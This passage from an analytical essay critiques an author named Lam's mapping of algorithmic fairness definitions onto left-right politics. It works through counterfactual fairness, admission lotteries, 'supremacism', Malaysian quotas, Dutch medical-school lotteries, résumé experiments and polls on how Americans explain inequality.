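Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, gives a simpler version. Suppose an admissions panel concludes that adversity lowers one group's SAT scores by an average of 100 points. It can then treat a 1500 from that group as similar to a 1600 from the other. Binns argues that individual and group fairness do not conflict in principle, but appear to when people don't state their assumptions about what caused the gap. Lam cites Binns to support his Yes and No entries, which is awkward because Binns mainly argues that the contrast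 behind them is superficial.

Bothmann, Peters and Bischl (2022), in *What Is Fairness?*, reach a similar view from Aristotle's principle that justice means treating equals equally and unequals unequally. No two people are alike in every respect, so a society has to decide which differences matter. Aristotle's principle is compatible with deciding that belonging to a group must not weaken a person's claim to a place, and also with deciding that it should strengthen the claim.

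People may also want a similarity measure to count some attributes and ignore others. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation*, ran an experiment on tools that predict reoffending. They concluded that a measure of similarity between defendants should take account of age and sex but ignore race. Under such a measure, a tool that had no data on a defendant's sex could violate individual fairness.

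If the supporters of every policy may choose their own measure, individual fairness rules nothing out. Binns notes that critics have called Aristotle's principle "empty" for this reason. Lam therefore has to fix some measure, and merit is a sensible choice. But he also says that the left regards apparent merit as distorted by systemic racism, so a No based on unadjusted merit is the right's verdict on affirmative action, and the left could enter a Yes.

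The row for group fairness has a related problem, because Lam's "No" for unawareness holds only if group fairness means equal selection rates. The broader meaning includes equalized odds, written here as D ⊥ A | Y, which means that the decision is independent of group among people with the same outcome. Replacing Y with W gives the formula that Lam assigns to the right, which also compares groups, but only their equally qualified members.

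Even the individual fairness of Dwork and colleagues is closely related to a group criterion. Eva, in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, connects it with "base rate tracking," which requires the gap between two groups' predictions to reflect the gap in their underlying rates. The calculation above suggests why, since the permitted gap of 20 points equaled the gap in qualification.

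### Counterfactuals and "Pearl's law"

In the last row of his table, Lam connects the left with Pearl's law of counterfactuals and interventions, and the right with Pearl's law of conditional independence. The formulas give little support for this, because D ⊥ A and D ⊥ A | W are both statements about frequencies. Given the decisions and a reliable list of who was qualified, anyone could check both by counting, as in the table of 200 applicants, without asking what would have happened to someone had they been in a different group.

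Pearl arranges causal questions on a ladder with three rungs. The lowest concerns association, or which things tend to occur together. The middle concerns intervention, or what happens if we change something. The top concerns counterfactuals, or what would have happened to a particular person if something had been different. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, puts equal selection rates on the lowest rung.

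Lam's description of a college that imagines the applicant in another group does belong on the top rung. But it describes a different criterion from D ⊥ A, one that Kusner and colleagues call counterfactual fairness. In the notation used here it is

P(D(a) = d | X = x, A = a) = P(D(a′) = d | X = x, A = a)

D(a) is the decision the applicant would receive as a member of group a, and D(a′) is the decision the same applicant would receive as a member of group a′. The part after the bar describes the actual applicant. The formula requires each decision to be equally likely in both cases.

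Applying the criterion takes three steps. Suppose an applicant from group 2 has a score of 60. The college first uses a causal model to infer the factors behind the score that group membership does not affect, such as talent. It then changes the applicant's group in the model while keeping those factors fixed. Finally, it calculates the score the applicant would have had in group 1. If that score is 75, and the college would admit a member of group 1 with a 75, it must admit this applicant too.

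Kusner and colleagues prove that a rule is counterfactually fair if it uses only information that group membership does not affect. In Lam's diagram, group membership (A) affects both merit and test scores, so neither qualifies. Unawareness will therefore usually fail to be counterfactually fair. Kusner and colleagues stress that their definition applies to individuals. The criterion that best fits Lam's account of the left's reasoning is therefore an individual one, although his table lists "No" for the left under individual fairness.

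Lam could still defend the row if counterfactual fairness were equivalent to equal selection rates. Rosenblatt and Witter (2022) argue that it nearly is in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity*. They first prove that a counterfactually fair rule produces equal selection rates, because it responds only to background factors, which the usual models assume are spread evenly across the groups. They then argue that anyone can make a rule with equal selection rates counterfactually fair by treating the rule's own output as an estimate of the background factors.

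Silva, who was one of Kusner's coauthors, accepts the first result for simple diagrams but rejects the claim that equal rates bring counterfactual fairness. His counterexample is a rule that measures each score against the average and spread of the applicant's own group:

(X − group average) / group spread

If each group's scores follow a bell curve centered on zero, a college that admits everyone above zero takes half of each group. But different upbringings may bring out different talents, so an applicant who is above average in group 2 might have been below average if raised in group 1. No experiment can show how often this would happen, because no one can be observed with both upbringings. If it happens at all, some applicants would have received a different decision in the other group, so the rule is not counterfactually fair even though the selection rates are equal.

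Silva's argument is stronger. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that their result applies when the analyst may choose the causal model, but a model chosen to make a rule pass doesn't show what would have happened to a real applicant. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) still cites Rosenblatt and Witter and treats the two definitions as equivalent.

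*Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) also gives Lam some support by proving that counterfactual fairness implies equal selection rates, provided that no hidden factor influences both the applicant's sex and the decision. Its example is graduate admissions at Berkeley, where women had a lower overall admission rate largely because they applied more often to departments that rejected most applicants. Counterfactual fairness in its basic form would require the university to offset even the effect of department choice. Kusner and colleagues allow for narrower versions that let group membership affect the decision through some routes, and a university could use one that permits this effect. Silva notes that these versions have no simple connection with equal selection rates.

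So in Lam's simple chain, a college that met the counterfactual standard would also satisfy D ⊥ A. *Counterfactually Fair Regression via Optimal Transport* (2026) shows that under different assumptions, counterfactual fairness instead amounts to equal rates among people with the same value of a background variable V. This condition has the same form as the right's formula, with V in place of W.

Anthis and Veitch show that what counterfactual fairness requires depends on where the data came from. If police bias affects which crimes enter the records but race does not affect who commits them, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to equal selection rates, the left's formula. If a hospital has data only on patients who had lab tests, and both sick people and richer people are more likely to get tested, counterfactual fairness is equivalent to equalized odds, which has the same form as the right's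 formula.

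## The lottery and its placement on the far left

Lam gives the far left the formula D ⊥ (A, W), which means that knowing both an applicant's group and merit does not help you predict the decision. A college can satisfy it by drawing names from a hat, so that every applicant has the same chance of admission, p.

The lottery satisfies both mainstream formulas. Equally qualified members of the two groups have the same chance p of selection, so D ⊥ A | W. Each group as a whole also has a selection rate of p, so D ⊥ A. The far-left criterion therefore implies the right's criterion as well as the left's, which is strange for a rule that Lam places further from the right than affirmative action.

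### Why satisfying both formulas usually takes a lottery

The reverse is also true if merit has only two levels and the groups differ in merit. That was the result for the invented college, with qualified shares of 60 and 40 percent, and it holds for any two shares q1 and q2 that differ. Suppose a college admits qualified applicants with probability p1 and unqualified applicants with probability p0, whatever their group. Group 1's selection rate is then p1q1 + p0(1 − q1), and group 2's is the same with q2 in place of q1. The left's formula requires the difference to be zero:

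(p1 − p0)(q1 − q2) = 0

Either the two groups are equally qualified (q1 = q2), or the college gives qualified and unqualified applicants the same chance (p1 = p0), which is a lottery.

A lottery would admit far fewer qualified students than unawareness or equal selection rates. On average, the invented college would admit 30 qualified and 20 unqualified applicants from group 1, and 20 qualified and 30 unqualified applicants from group 2. That makes 50 qualified students, compared with 100 under unawareness and 90 under equal selection rates. Group 2 gets about 50 places under either a lottery or equal selection rates, but a lottery gives half as many of them to its qualified members. A lottery also equalizes the selection rates only on average. About one draw in three would split the places at least as unevenly as 54 to 46.

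With more than two levels of merit, a college can sometimes satisfy both formulas and still reward merit. Suppose 100 applicants from each group have high, middle or low merit:

| | High | Middle | Low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| Group 2 | 20 | 60 | 20 |

The college admits everyone with high merit, half of those with middle merit (chosen at random) and nobody with low merit. It takes 50 people from each group, and equally qualified people have equal chances. This works because the groups have the same average merit and differ only in how spread out they are. Suppose group 1 instead had more people at the high level, and also more people at the middle level or above. To keep both equal numbers and equal chances, the college would have to hold a lottery among all applicants regardless of merit or, at some point on the scale, prefer less qualified applicants to more qualified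 ones.

A person who thinks the left and the right are each partly correct, and therefore insists on satisfying both formulas, can arrive at a lottery without holding any far-left belief.

### How counterfactual fairness can lead to a lottery

Counterfactual fairness, which compares an applicant's chance of admission with the chance the same applicant would have had in another group, is a special case of path-specific fairness. Under path-specific fairness, the college chooses which routes in the causal diagram the imagined change of group follows, such as the route through test coaching but not the one through real preparation. Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) prove in *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* that, under fairly mild assumptions, path-specific fairness requires a college to give every applicant the same chance of admission.

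An example shows how the proof works. Suppose the college sees only each applicant's group and test score, and the applicant with the best chance of admission is a member of group 1 with a score of 90 and an 80 percent chance. Upbringing affects people differently, so nobody knows what this person would have scored in group 2, and we assume that any score is possible. The definition requires the average chance across all those possible scores to be 80 percent as well. Since nobody has a chance above 80 percent, the average can be that high only if every member of group 2 has an 80 percent chance, whatever their score.

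A member of group 1 with a terrible score would have had some score if they had been in group 2, and every score in group 2 brings an 80 percent chance of admission. So this person must have an 80 percent chance too. If the college has room for only half its applicants, it has to lower everyone's chance to 50 percent.

The result depends on three assumptions. The definition must compare applicants with identical records, which some versions of path-specific fairness do not do. Every applicant must have some chance of having received any other score had they belonged to the other group. Finally, group membership must affect everything in the college's records. If the college also recorded age, and race had no effect on age, it could admit people only by age, which would be little better than a lottery.

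The second assumption fails if belonging to group 2 lowers everyone's score by the same amount, say 15 points. The college could then set group 2's cutoff 15 points lower and satisfy the definition without a lottery. Nilforoshan and colleagues regard such uniform effects as the exception, and that seems right for something as complicated as education.

They also simulated a college with 100,000 applicants and room for half of them. A third of the applicants came from a group with fewer educational opportunities and lower average scores. The researchers looked for the policy that satisfied the definition and best served a mixture of two goals, more graduates and more students from that group. The best policy the definition allowed was a lottery that gave every applicant a 50 percent chance of admission. Without that constraint, the college could have had both more graduates and more students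 from the disadvantaged group. The size of the loss depends on the numbers they put into the simulation, but they prove that some loss of this kind is almost unavoidable under broad conditions.

This result does not fit the political mapping. Nilforoshan and colleagues say that definitions in this family can be understood as formal versions of disparate treatment, the legal idea that Lam associates with the right. A college could start from the belief that race should not influence admissions, extend it to every indirect influence, and end up with the rule that Lam places on the far left.

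### Equal chances and unequal results

Lam's table has a Yes for the lottery under individual fairness. This is correct by the definition of Dwork and colleagues, because the gap between any two applicants' chances is zero and cannot exceed the distance between them. Unlike the entries for the other rules, this one doesn't depend on how anyone measures similarity. The definition limits how differently a college may treat similar people but doesn't require it to treat different people differently, so a lottery can give the best and worst applicants the same chance and still satisfy it.

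The definition also concerns chances, not results. Two applicants with identical records have the same prospects before the draw, but afterwards one may have a place and the other may not. Lam also counts fixed rules that admit everybody or refuse everybody, which do give equal results. These three policies all satisfy D ⊥ (A, W), but they have little in common politically. Admitting everybody resembles universal public services, which many people on the left favor, although a college with 100 places and 200 applicants can't do it. A town that closes its swimming pool to all residents in order to keep Black residents out also satisfies the formula, but its policy is not far-left.

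The philosopher John Broome's 1990 paper *Fairness* offered an influential account of how equal chances relate to equal results. Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that, on this account, fairness means satisfying claims in proportion to their strength. A person has a claim to something if others owe it to that person, perhaps because of need, a right or a debt of gratitude.

If two people have equal claims to one indivisible thing, the only perfectly fair result is that neither gets it. That is usually a waste, so there is a reason other than fairness to give it to someone. A lottery is then the second-best option, since it gives the two people equal chances but unequal outcomes. According to Piller, Broome's theory recommends a lottery only when the benefit of giving the thing to someone outweighs this loss of fairness. On this theory, children have a valid point about fairness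 when they would rather cancel a family outing than let a sibling win the choice of destination.

Philosophers disagree about how much a lottery's equal chances matter. Broome would weigh them against fairness in the results. Lazenby (2014), in *Broome on Fairness and Lotteries*, argues that fairness in the results always comes first, so chances matter only when the results are equally fair.

All this supports an equal-chance lottery only among people with equal claims. When claims differ, Broome prefers a weighted lottery, which gives people with stronger claims a better chance. If two equally hungry people should each have a 50 percent chance of some food, he argues, it is implausible that one of them should lose all chance by becoming very slightly less hungry. Brad Hooker objects with the case of a medicine that could save either one person's life or another person's little finger. Even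 a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving the finger instead seems too high. Piller replies that Broome's theory does not recommend a weighted lottery when claims are so far apart, because a win for the weaker claim would be very unfair.

*Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (Jain, Creel and Wilson, 2024) applies the theory to algorithms through two conditions. People with stronger claims must have better chances, and everyone with a claim must have some chance. An algorithm that always picks the top-ranked candidates breaks the second condition, while an equal-chance lottery among people with unequal claims breaks the first. So if merit strengthens an applicant's claim to a place, this argument for randomness counts against Lam's lottery.

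Their other reasons concern error. In a standard census dataset for testing algorithms, 95 percent of people have recorded characteristics that match those of both high and low earners, so an algorithm that treats identical records identically is bound to misjudge some people. The same people can also be misjudged repeatedly. More than 60 percent of Fortune 100 companies use hiring software from one vendor, HireVue, and if employers rank candidates with the same model, an applicant whose score is too low may be rejected everywhere. Some randomness would distribute the mistakes among more people. You can accept this argument without believing that the data are biased against any particular group.

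A weighted lottery also has a different place in the mapping. Suppose the invented college gives each qualified applicant a 75 percent chance of admission and each unqualified applicant a 25 percent chance. On average it admits 55 people from group 1 and 45 from group 2. Equally qualified people have equal chances, so D ⊥ A | W holds, but the selection rates differ, so D ⊥ A fails. This lottery's formula therefore puts it in the column for the right.

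The same goes for a lottery above a merit threshold. If the college had only 50 places and drew names from its 100 qualified applicants, it would admit about 30 people from group 1 and 20 from group 2. *The Equality of Lotteries* (Saunders, 2008) defends lotteries of roughly this kind as a way to break ties between equal claims. Saunders accepts that academic ability may give some pupils a stronger claim to academic resources, and that selection can measure that ability. His argument is about how to choose between pupils once selection can't distinguish them any further.

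### Who has used lotteries

Saunders was defending the English council of Brighton and Hove, whose decision to allocate school places by lottery had caused a public outcry. He was comparing the lottery with giving places to the children who lived nearest. In the United States, charter schools, which are publicly funded but independently run, commonly hold a lottery when too many families apply. Many conservatives support charter schools, and although they may like the schools more than the lottery, they evidently do not regard the lottery as a far-left imposition. Jain and colleagues also mention lotteries for COVID-19 treatments.

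The Netherlands has the longest experience with lotteries for admission to demanding university courses, the case that matters most here. According to *Selection and lottery in medical school admissions*, Dutch medical schools first used a plain lottery and later one weighted by school grades. Under the weighted lottery, applicants with an average of at least 8 out of 10 were guaranteed a place. Even those without a guarantee were already a selected group, since Dutch university applicants mostly come from a six-year pre-university track.

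Selection gradually replaced the lottery. *Lessons learned from 15 years of non-grades-based selection for medical school* reports that from 2000 medical schools could choose up to half of their students by their own procedures, and that this share eventually reached 100 percent. The national lottery ended with the 2017–2018 academic year. *How Different Medical School Selection Processes Call upon Different Personality Characteristics* describes the mixed system at Groningen for students who started between 2009 and 2011. The best school-leavers got in directly, other applicants could try the university's selection procedure, and those it rejected entered the weighted lottery for the remaining places.

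*Effects of medical school selection on student motivation* concludes that selection brought only small gains over a lottery, possibly because nearly all Dutch medical students do well however they get in. *Investigating the support for equitable admissions policies in health professions education* reports that inequality of opportunity rose as health courses moved from lotteries to selection. Under full selection, applicants from the wealthiest tenth of households had 28 percent higher odds of admission than others. The odds were 27 percent higher for children of health professionals and 35 percent higher for women. Someone on the left might object to the advantage for wealthy families, but people of any politics might object to paying for a selection procedure that brings such small gains.

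In 2023 the Dutch parliament restored lotteries as an option for university courses with limited places. Robbert Dijkgraaf, the education minister from the centrist liberal party D66, defended the bill. One speaker in the lower house, the Tweede Kamer, repeated the old complaint that a lottery is "dumb chance" and hurts exceptionally talented applicants who have worked as hard as they can. The Socialist Party, the Greens and Labour voted for the bill, as did the Christian Democrats, the conservative-liberal VVD and Geert Wilders's far-right PVV (Tweede Kamer, 2023). Only two small groups, both well to the right, voted against it. The bill also passed the upper house, where three groups on the right opposed it (Eerste Kamer, 2023).

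These votes are weaker evidence than they look. The law let each course choose selection, a plain lottery or a combination of the two, so a party could vote for it without wanting any course to use a lottery. The VVD also obtained an amendment that lets courses reject applicants with low selection scores before the draw. Parties may also accept policies their voters dislike.

Despite the broad majority, there is some sign of a left-right pattern. All the opposition came from the right, and an opinion column in Wynia's Week, *Met kansengelijkheid krijgen we niet de beste dokters* ("Equal opportunity won't get us the best doctors"), says that the left-wing parties would most like to replace selection with a lottery. According to the column, their reason is that rich parents can buy private tutoring and poor parents can't. This is the kind of external attribution Lam describes. However, the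 column links lotteries with the ordinary left rather than the far left, and the lottery it discusses is among applicants who have already qualified for university.

### Lotteries and need

The best case for putting the lottery on the far left is based on how much each group trusts the data. In Lam's description, people on the right use the records as they stand, and people on the left use them with a correction. Someone further left might think that grades and test scores mostly record privilege, and that no correction could make them usable. This would separate the far left from the left, which Lam's plus and minus signs don't do.

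But a radical who rejects the grades still has to choose a replacement, and far-left traditions have rarely chosen chance. Karl Marx's slogan for a developed communist society was that each person should receive according to their needs. In the stage before that, he expected people to receive goods in proportion to their work. A lottery ignores need and work just as it ignores test scores. If a city allocates apartments by lottery, a homeless family has the same chance as a family that wants a shorter commute.

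A socialist housing officer would presumably put the homeless family first. In Lam's notation, W stands for the quality that the decision ought to reward, which here would be need. Equally needy families should then have equal chances whatever their race. This condition is D ⊥ A | W, the formula that Lam assigns to the political right.

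## Supremacism and its placement on the far right

Lam's criterion for the far right is "D is not independent of A", the negation of the left's formula. A college meets this criterion whenever knowing an applicant's group (A) helps at all to predict the admission decision (D).

### A criterion that almost any policy meets

Suppose the invented college deliberately favors group 1, admitting 80 people from that group, 20 of them unqualified, and only 20 from group 2, where it rejects half of the qualified applicants. This policy meets the criterion. Unawareness with an accurate test, which admits 60 and 40, also meets it, as does a modest preference for group 2 that admits 55 and 45. Of the 101 ways to divide 100 places between two groups, all but the even split count as supremacism under this formula.

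The formula also misses a policy that clearly belongs on the far right. In 1920 Hungary passed a law to reduce the number of Jewish students by requiring universities to keep each "race and nationality's" share of students close to its share of the population. If the whole population is the pool, that amounts to equal selection rates, the formula Lam assigns to the left.

A better criterion would compare people with identical records. If group 2 is the disadvantaged group, it would be

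P(D = 1 | X = x, A = 2) < P(D = 1 | X = x, A = 1)

An applicant from group 2 then has a lower chance than an applicant from group 1 with the same grades and scores. A blind rule cannot meet this condition, because it gives identical records identical chances. Replacing X with merit W would work less well, because the college whose test understated group 2's scores admitted qualified applicants at unequal rates without looking at anyone's group.

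Lam could have included supremacism in the political table, since he describes it elsewhere as a negative direct effect of A on D.

### Two tables that disagree

In the table that adds up direct and indirect effects, Lam gives supremacism a total effect of zero. This contradicts the political table. Nothing in his diagram affects A, so no hidden common cause can link group and decision, and the total effect is simply the gap in admission rates:

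total effect = P(D = 1 | A = 2) − P(D = 1 | A = 1)

A yes-or-no decision is independent of group if the gap is zero, so supremacism violates independence in one table and satisfies it in the other.

The college that admits 80 and 20 has a total effect of −60 percentage points. A blind rule would have produced −20, and the deliberate preference adds −40. Lam's further table, which sets aside beliefs about bias, describes the college correctly. In it, he marks both effects as negative and calls the total "doubly negative".

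The zero comes from counting only what the believer regards as bias. A supremacist might think that 20 of the 40 group 2 members who passed the test owe their scores to years of favoritism, and that 20 people in group 1 failed only because others got the help. On this view, 80 members of group 1 and 20 members of group 2 deserve places. The 80–20 split admits exactly those people, so it satisfies D ⊥ A | W, the formula Lam assigns to the mainstream right.

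The political table therefore describes unawareness as its supporters see it but supremacism as its opponents see it. If Lam had taken the supporters' view of both, the right and the far right could have shared a formula. If he had ignored beliefs in both cases, unawareness would also have counted as "D is not independent of A" whenever the groups differed in merit.

Supremacists and supporters of affirmative action both think they are canceling a bias in the disadvantaged group's records. They differ only over the direction of that bias, with supremacists believing the records are too high and supporters of affirmative action believing they are too low.

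The two still aren't equally reasonable, because the claim can be checked against evidence. A college could compare students from the two groups who entered with the same score. If those from group 2 later do better, the test probably understated their ability, which would mean the supremacist is wrong about the direction of the test's error. The comparison isn't conclusive, because it covers only admitted students and later grades can be biased too. But it uses the outcome Y, which Lam's four criteria leave out.

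### Malaysia's preferences for a majority

Lam's signs also depend on knowing which group is disadvantaged, which is part of the dispute in Malaysia. The bumiputera (ethnic Malays and other indigenous groups) form the majority and dominate politics, but have historically been poorer than the Chinese minority. AppliedHE traces preferences for Malays back to colonial appointments to elite administrative posts. Article 153 of the constitution later protected such preferences, and public universities began using quotas in 1971.

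Today the state reserves 90 percent of the places in its matriculation programme, a route into university, for bumiputera students. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim defends the quota with the usual case for affirmative action. In April 2026 he said it would stay, to keep the gap between rich and poor from widening, according to The Star's *Anwar* (2026). The Vibes' *Education quota for Bumiputera to remain* also quotes him as saying that in the 1960s and 1970s the University of Malaya's engineering faculty had no Malays and its medical faculty was only 12 percent Malay.

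Members of the minorities can describe the same policy as one in which a dominant group reserves places for itself. Most of them apply through a different examination, the STPM. Aliran's *University admissions* notes that people generally regard the STPM as harder, and that matriculation students are far more successful at getting into courses such as medicine and law. The quota has the signs of supremacism if power determines who is disadvantaged and of affirmative action if wealth does, and Lam's diagram provides no way to decide between the two.

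A policy's details can help show whether it fits its justification. Koh Sin Yee of Monash University Malaysia told Times Higher Education (*Malaysia debates future of race-based admissions quota*) that the quota seems neither clearly needs-based nor merit-based. If poverty is the reason for helping, a poor Indian family has much the same claim to help as a poor Malay family. The government has made some concession to merit. The Sun Daily's *All top SPM scorers secure automatic matriculation places* (2026) reports that all 6,717 students with at least ten A grades in the national school examination were to receive an offer regardless of race, though the 90 percent quota remained.

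Malaysia has also tried something closer to unawareness. Times Higher Education reported on a trial year in which its universities replaced quotas with selection on merit. Malays received 68.9 percent of the 32,752 places, more than the quota had given them. Most successful Malay applicants held matriculation or diploma qualifications, while most non-Malays had qualified another way. A rule that ignores race can still favor one group if the groups earn their grades in different examinations. Minority critics considered the change deceptive.

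Rival governing coalitions have kept the matriculation quota. It's hard to see what Lam's scale would gain by calling it either left-wing or far-right.

### Class origin in communist states

Some communist governments discriminated against people because of their family background. Soviet universities in the 1920s preferred the children of workers and peasants and excluded many children of priests, merchants and nobles. During China's Cultural Revolution, one faction of the Red Guards held that people inherited their class standing from their parents, whatever their own circumstances.

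A supporter could defend these penalties in Lam's terms by arguing that the children of the old elite had books, tutors and educated parents, so their records made them look better than they were, and the state used their origin to offset the advantage. On this argument, the advantage is a positive indirect effect and the penalty is a negative direct effect, and the two add up to zero.

Shortly after a revolution, this looks like affirmative action for workers, because the old elite is still the advantaged group. But the penalties could outlast the advantage. A landlord's grandchild in Maoist China might have grown up poor and stigmatized, years after the family lost its land. In that case, the penalty fell on a disadvantaged group. Anyone who still believed that group's records were inflated held the view that Lam calls supremacism. His signs would therefore place a policy of the Maoist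 far left on the far right.

Lam could reply that his table is about race and sex, and that class origin isn't a protected attribute in American law. But he would be keeping the label only by restricting the cases, since nothing in the diagram depends on which attribute A stands for. A stronger reply is that many of these penalties had little to do with inflated grades. In communist Czechoslovakia, for instance, access to higher education depended on the political compliance of students and their families. A government that rejects a dissident's child is usually punishing the family, and may know that the child's grades are accurate.

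### Inflated records or unequal standing

The same doubt applies to white supremacism itself. According to *Inverting the Lens*, a study of white Americans' racial attitudes, slavery and the oppression that followed it drew on biological racism, the doctrine that Black people are genetically inferior. Under segregation, Southern universities refused all Black applicants whatever their grades, so they had no use for an estimate of how far anyone's grades were inflated. They also weren't correcting for years of preferential treatment of Black applicants, because there had been none.

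Most ideas of fairness share the assumption that everyone's claim counts, and differ on how strong each claim is. A person who thinks a group's records are inflated can accept that assumption. They want a correction of a certain size, and evidence that the records are accurate should persuade them to drop it. Someone who believes that a group's members have a lesser claim, however qualified they are, rejects the assumption, so no evidence about test scores would change the rule they prefer.

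Sincere belief that something is fair isn't enough to make it a kind of fairness, because the category would then exclude nothing. Supremacists may well think their rule fair, as Lam supposes, and segregationists did call their arrangements just. It would be clearer to treat the denial of equal standing as a rejection of fairness between groups, and the belief that records are inflated as a mistaken (or occasionally correct) view about data. People usually mean the denial of equal standing by "supremacism", while Lam's signs describe the belief about records.

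### What the résumé experiment measured

Lam's only evidence for supremacism is the résumé experiment. For *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, Bertrand and Mullainathan (2003) answered more than 1,300 job advertisements in Boston and Chicago with 4,890 invented résumés. They usually sent each employer two stronger and two weaker résumés, and randomly gave one in each pair a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name.

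Employers called back 10.06 percent of the applicants with white names and 6.70 percent of those with Black names. A white name raised the callback rate by as much as an estimated eight more years of experience would. A better résumé raised the rate from 8.8 to 11.3 percent for white applicants but only from 6.4 to 7.0 percent for Black applicants, and the smaller increase could easily be due to chance.

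Because the names were assigned at random, they had no systematic connection with résumé quality. The experiment therefore measured the arrow from A to D, or at least from perceived race to the decision, and found it negative. This is strong evidence of overt discrimination, but it does not show that employers thought they were correcting for inflated records.

Bertrand and Mullainathan considered an explanation very close to Lam's, that employers might discount Black applicants' skills because affirmative action had made them easier to acquire. They found this plausible for an honor such as employee of the month but less so for skills that an employer can verify. It also fits poorly with work experience, because if Black applicants find it harder to get hired, their past jobs should impress an employer more.

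Other explanations had problems too. Employers who simply disliked Black workers should have lost more by rejecting the well-qualified ones, and employers who used race to guess at missing information should have given more weight to good credentials. The researchers suggested that busy employers might stop reading when they saw a Black name. That would explain why better credentials hardly helped, without any theory about bias in the data.

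The evidence that employers sometimes discount credentials in this way is somewhat better. In *Incentivized Resume Rating*, Kessler, Low and Sullivan (2019) asked firms recruiting at the University of Pennsylvania to rate résumés they knew were invented. The firms had reason to answer honestly because the researchers used their ratings to match them with real students. A prestigious internship raised the ratings of white women less than those of white men. The researchers suggest, as one possible reason, that recruiters thought other employers favored diversity, which would make the internship a weaker sign of ability.

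If that is right, these recruiters marked down a group's records because they believed the records were inflated. But most of the firms reported valuing diversity. The study found no discrimination by race or sex on average, although firms looking for science and engineering students rated white women and nonwhite men lower. A recruiter can hold the belief that Lam assigns to the far right without having far-right politics.

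### Beliefs about anti-white bias

Many Americans think white people face discrimination. *Whites See Racism as a Zero-Sum Game That They Are Now Losing* (Norton and Sommers, 2011) found that white respondents thought bias against white people had grown as bias against Black people declined, and that on average they considered anti-white bias the bigger problem. The study surveyed only 209 white people. When white Americans answered similar questions nearly a decade later, only conservatives thought their own group was losing.

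In an April 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center (2025), 45 percent of white adults said that white people face at least some discrimination, compared with 27 percent of Hispanic, 24 percent of Black and 20 percent of Asian adults. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say so. The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Republicans Are Less Likely Than Democrats to Believe Black Americans Face Discrimination* reports that 38 percent of all Americans said this about white people and 74 percent said it about Black people. Because these figures total 112 percent, at least 12 percent of Americans must think that both groups face discrimination.

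Researchers know less about where the belief comes from. A 2014 study reported that reading about racial progress made white people who considered the social hierarchy legitimate more likely to see themselves as victims. Dolan (2018), *Study on racial progress and perceptions of anti-White bias fails to replicate*, reports that key results from that study failed to replicate.

These beliefs give some support to Lam's idea that members of an advantaged group can feel wronged, but they don't show that such people want to penalize anyone. Someone who thinks colleges discriminate against white applicants today can ask for unawareness. Critics of Malaysia's quotas make a similar request. AppliedHE reports on a graduate there who wanted universities to practice meritocracy instead.

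That complaint leads to supremacism only if a person also believes that past preferences inflated a group's records, so that a blind rule would carry the old favoritism forward. The Pew question was about discrimination in society, not the accuracy of anyone's grades. A white adult who answered yes could want a blind rule, a penalty or no change.

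## From beliefs about biased data to a choice of rule

Under the mapping, the mainstream left and right have much less freedom than that. Lam writes that "all we need to know" to judge whether an outcome is unfair is whether we attribute it to internal or external causes. An external attribution then leads to affirmative action and an internal one to unawareness. This holds only if left and right explain inequality differently and if the explanation determines the rule. There is good evidence that their explanations differ, but those explanations don't determine the rule.

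### How left and right explain inequality

When asked about a problem such as poverty, conservatives more often cite the choices and character of the people affected, and liberals more often cite their circumstances. Psychologists call this difference the ideo-attribution effect. In *Dispositions, Scripts, or Motivated Correction?* (2002), Linda Skitka and colleagues tried to find out why it occurs. A later chapter by Skitka and Washburn compares three possible reasons. Liberals and conservatives may have different habits of mind, they may repeat explanations they have heard from their own side, or they may reason their way to an explanation that suits their values.

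A general habit of mind should also affect how people explain things unrelated to politics. The researchers tested this with a quiz game in which one player writes the questions and the other answers them. Onlookers usually conclude that the questioner knows more, forgetting the advantage of choosing the questions. Liberals made this mistake about as readily as conservatives. When liberals had to explain a social problem while doing a second task, their explanations were much more like those of conservatives. Apparently they first blamed the person and revised that judgment only when they had attention to spare.

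Conservatives revise their first thoughts too. In *When Values and Attributions Collide*, Morgan, Mullen and Skitka (2010) asked people about US Marines accused of killing Iraqi civilians, and this time conservatives were more inclined than liberals to cite circumstances.

These results complicate Lam's argument that people's attributions lead them to favor a particular rule. If people choose explanations that suit their values, someone who already dislikes racial preferences may find internal explanations more convincing for that reason. Attributions and rules would still correlate, but changing someone's mind about the causes of inequality might not change the rule they favor.

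Polls show large differences between the parties. In January 2020, Pew asked 12,638 American adults why some people are rich and others are poor. Brewminate and The Christian Post published the results by party, counting people who lean toward a party as members.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| People are rich mainly because they had more advantages | 82% | 45% |
| People are poor mainly because they faced more obstacles | 86% | 55% |

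The gaps are 37 and 31 percentage points. But most Republicans still gave the external explanation for poverty, "obstacles".

The answers also change over time. In 2017, Republicans chose hard work over advantages as the reason for wealth by 66 to 21 percent, according to Marketplace (2017). By 2020 the split was 53 to 45. Pew Research Center's *Most Americans Point to Circumstances, Not Work Ethic* reports that both parties had moved toward the external explanation since 2018. The comparison with 2017 may exaggerate the shift, because 13 percent of Republicans gave neither answer that year and 2 percent did in 2020.

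Many people seem to hold both kinds of explanation at once. QOSHE's *Don't blame racism for inequality in America* (2025), an opinion column, reports that 88 percent of Republicans and 60 percent of Democrats believe that people who work will be able to succeed. A column is a weaker source than a pollster's own report, and its figures come from a different year. Still, if 86 percent of Democrats blame obstacles for poverty and 60 percent think work brings success, at least 46 percent must believe both.

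None of these questions mentioned race or sex. A person could blame poverty in general on bad luck but attribute the gap between two groups to their cultures, or the reverse. The polls therefore support Lam's description of the two sides only indirectly, and only as a tendency.

### Two meanings of "biased data"

In Lam's exam example, the external explanation is that the test was too hard or that the professor taught the material badly. He treats these as one complaint, but they differ in whether the grade is right. A faulty test gives the wrong grade to a student who may know the subject, whereas a badly taught student doesn't know the subject and gets the right grade. Either way, the student can fairly say the result was somebody else's fault.

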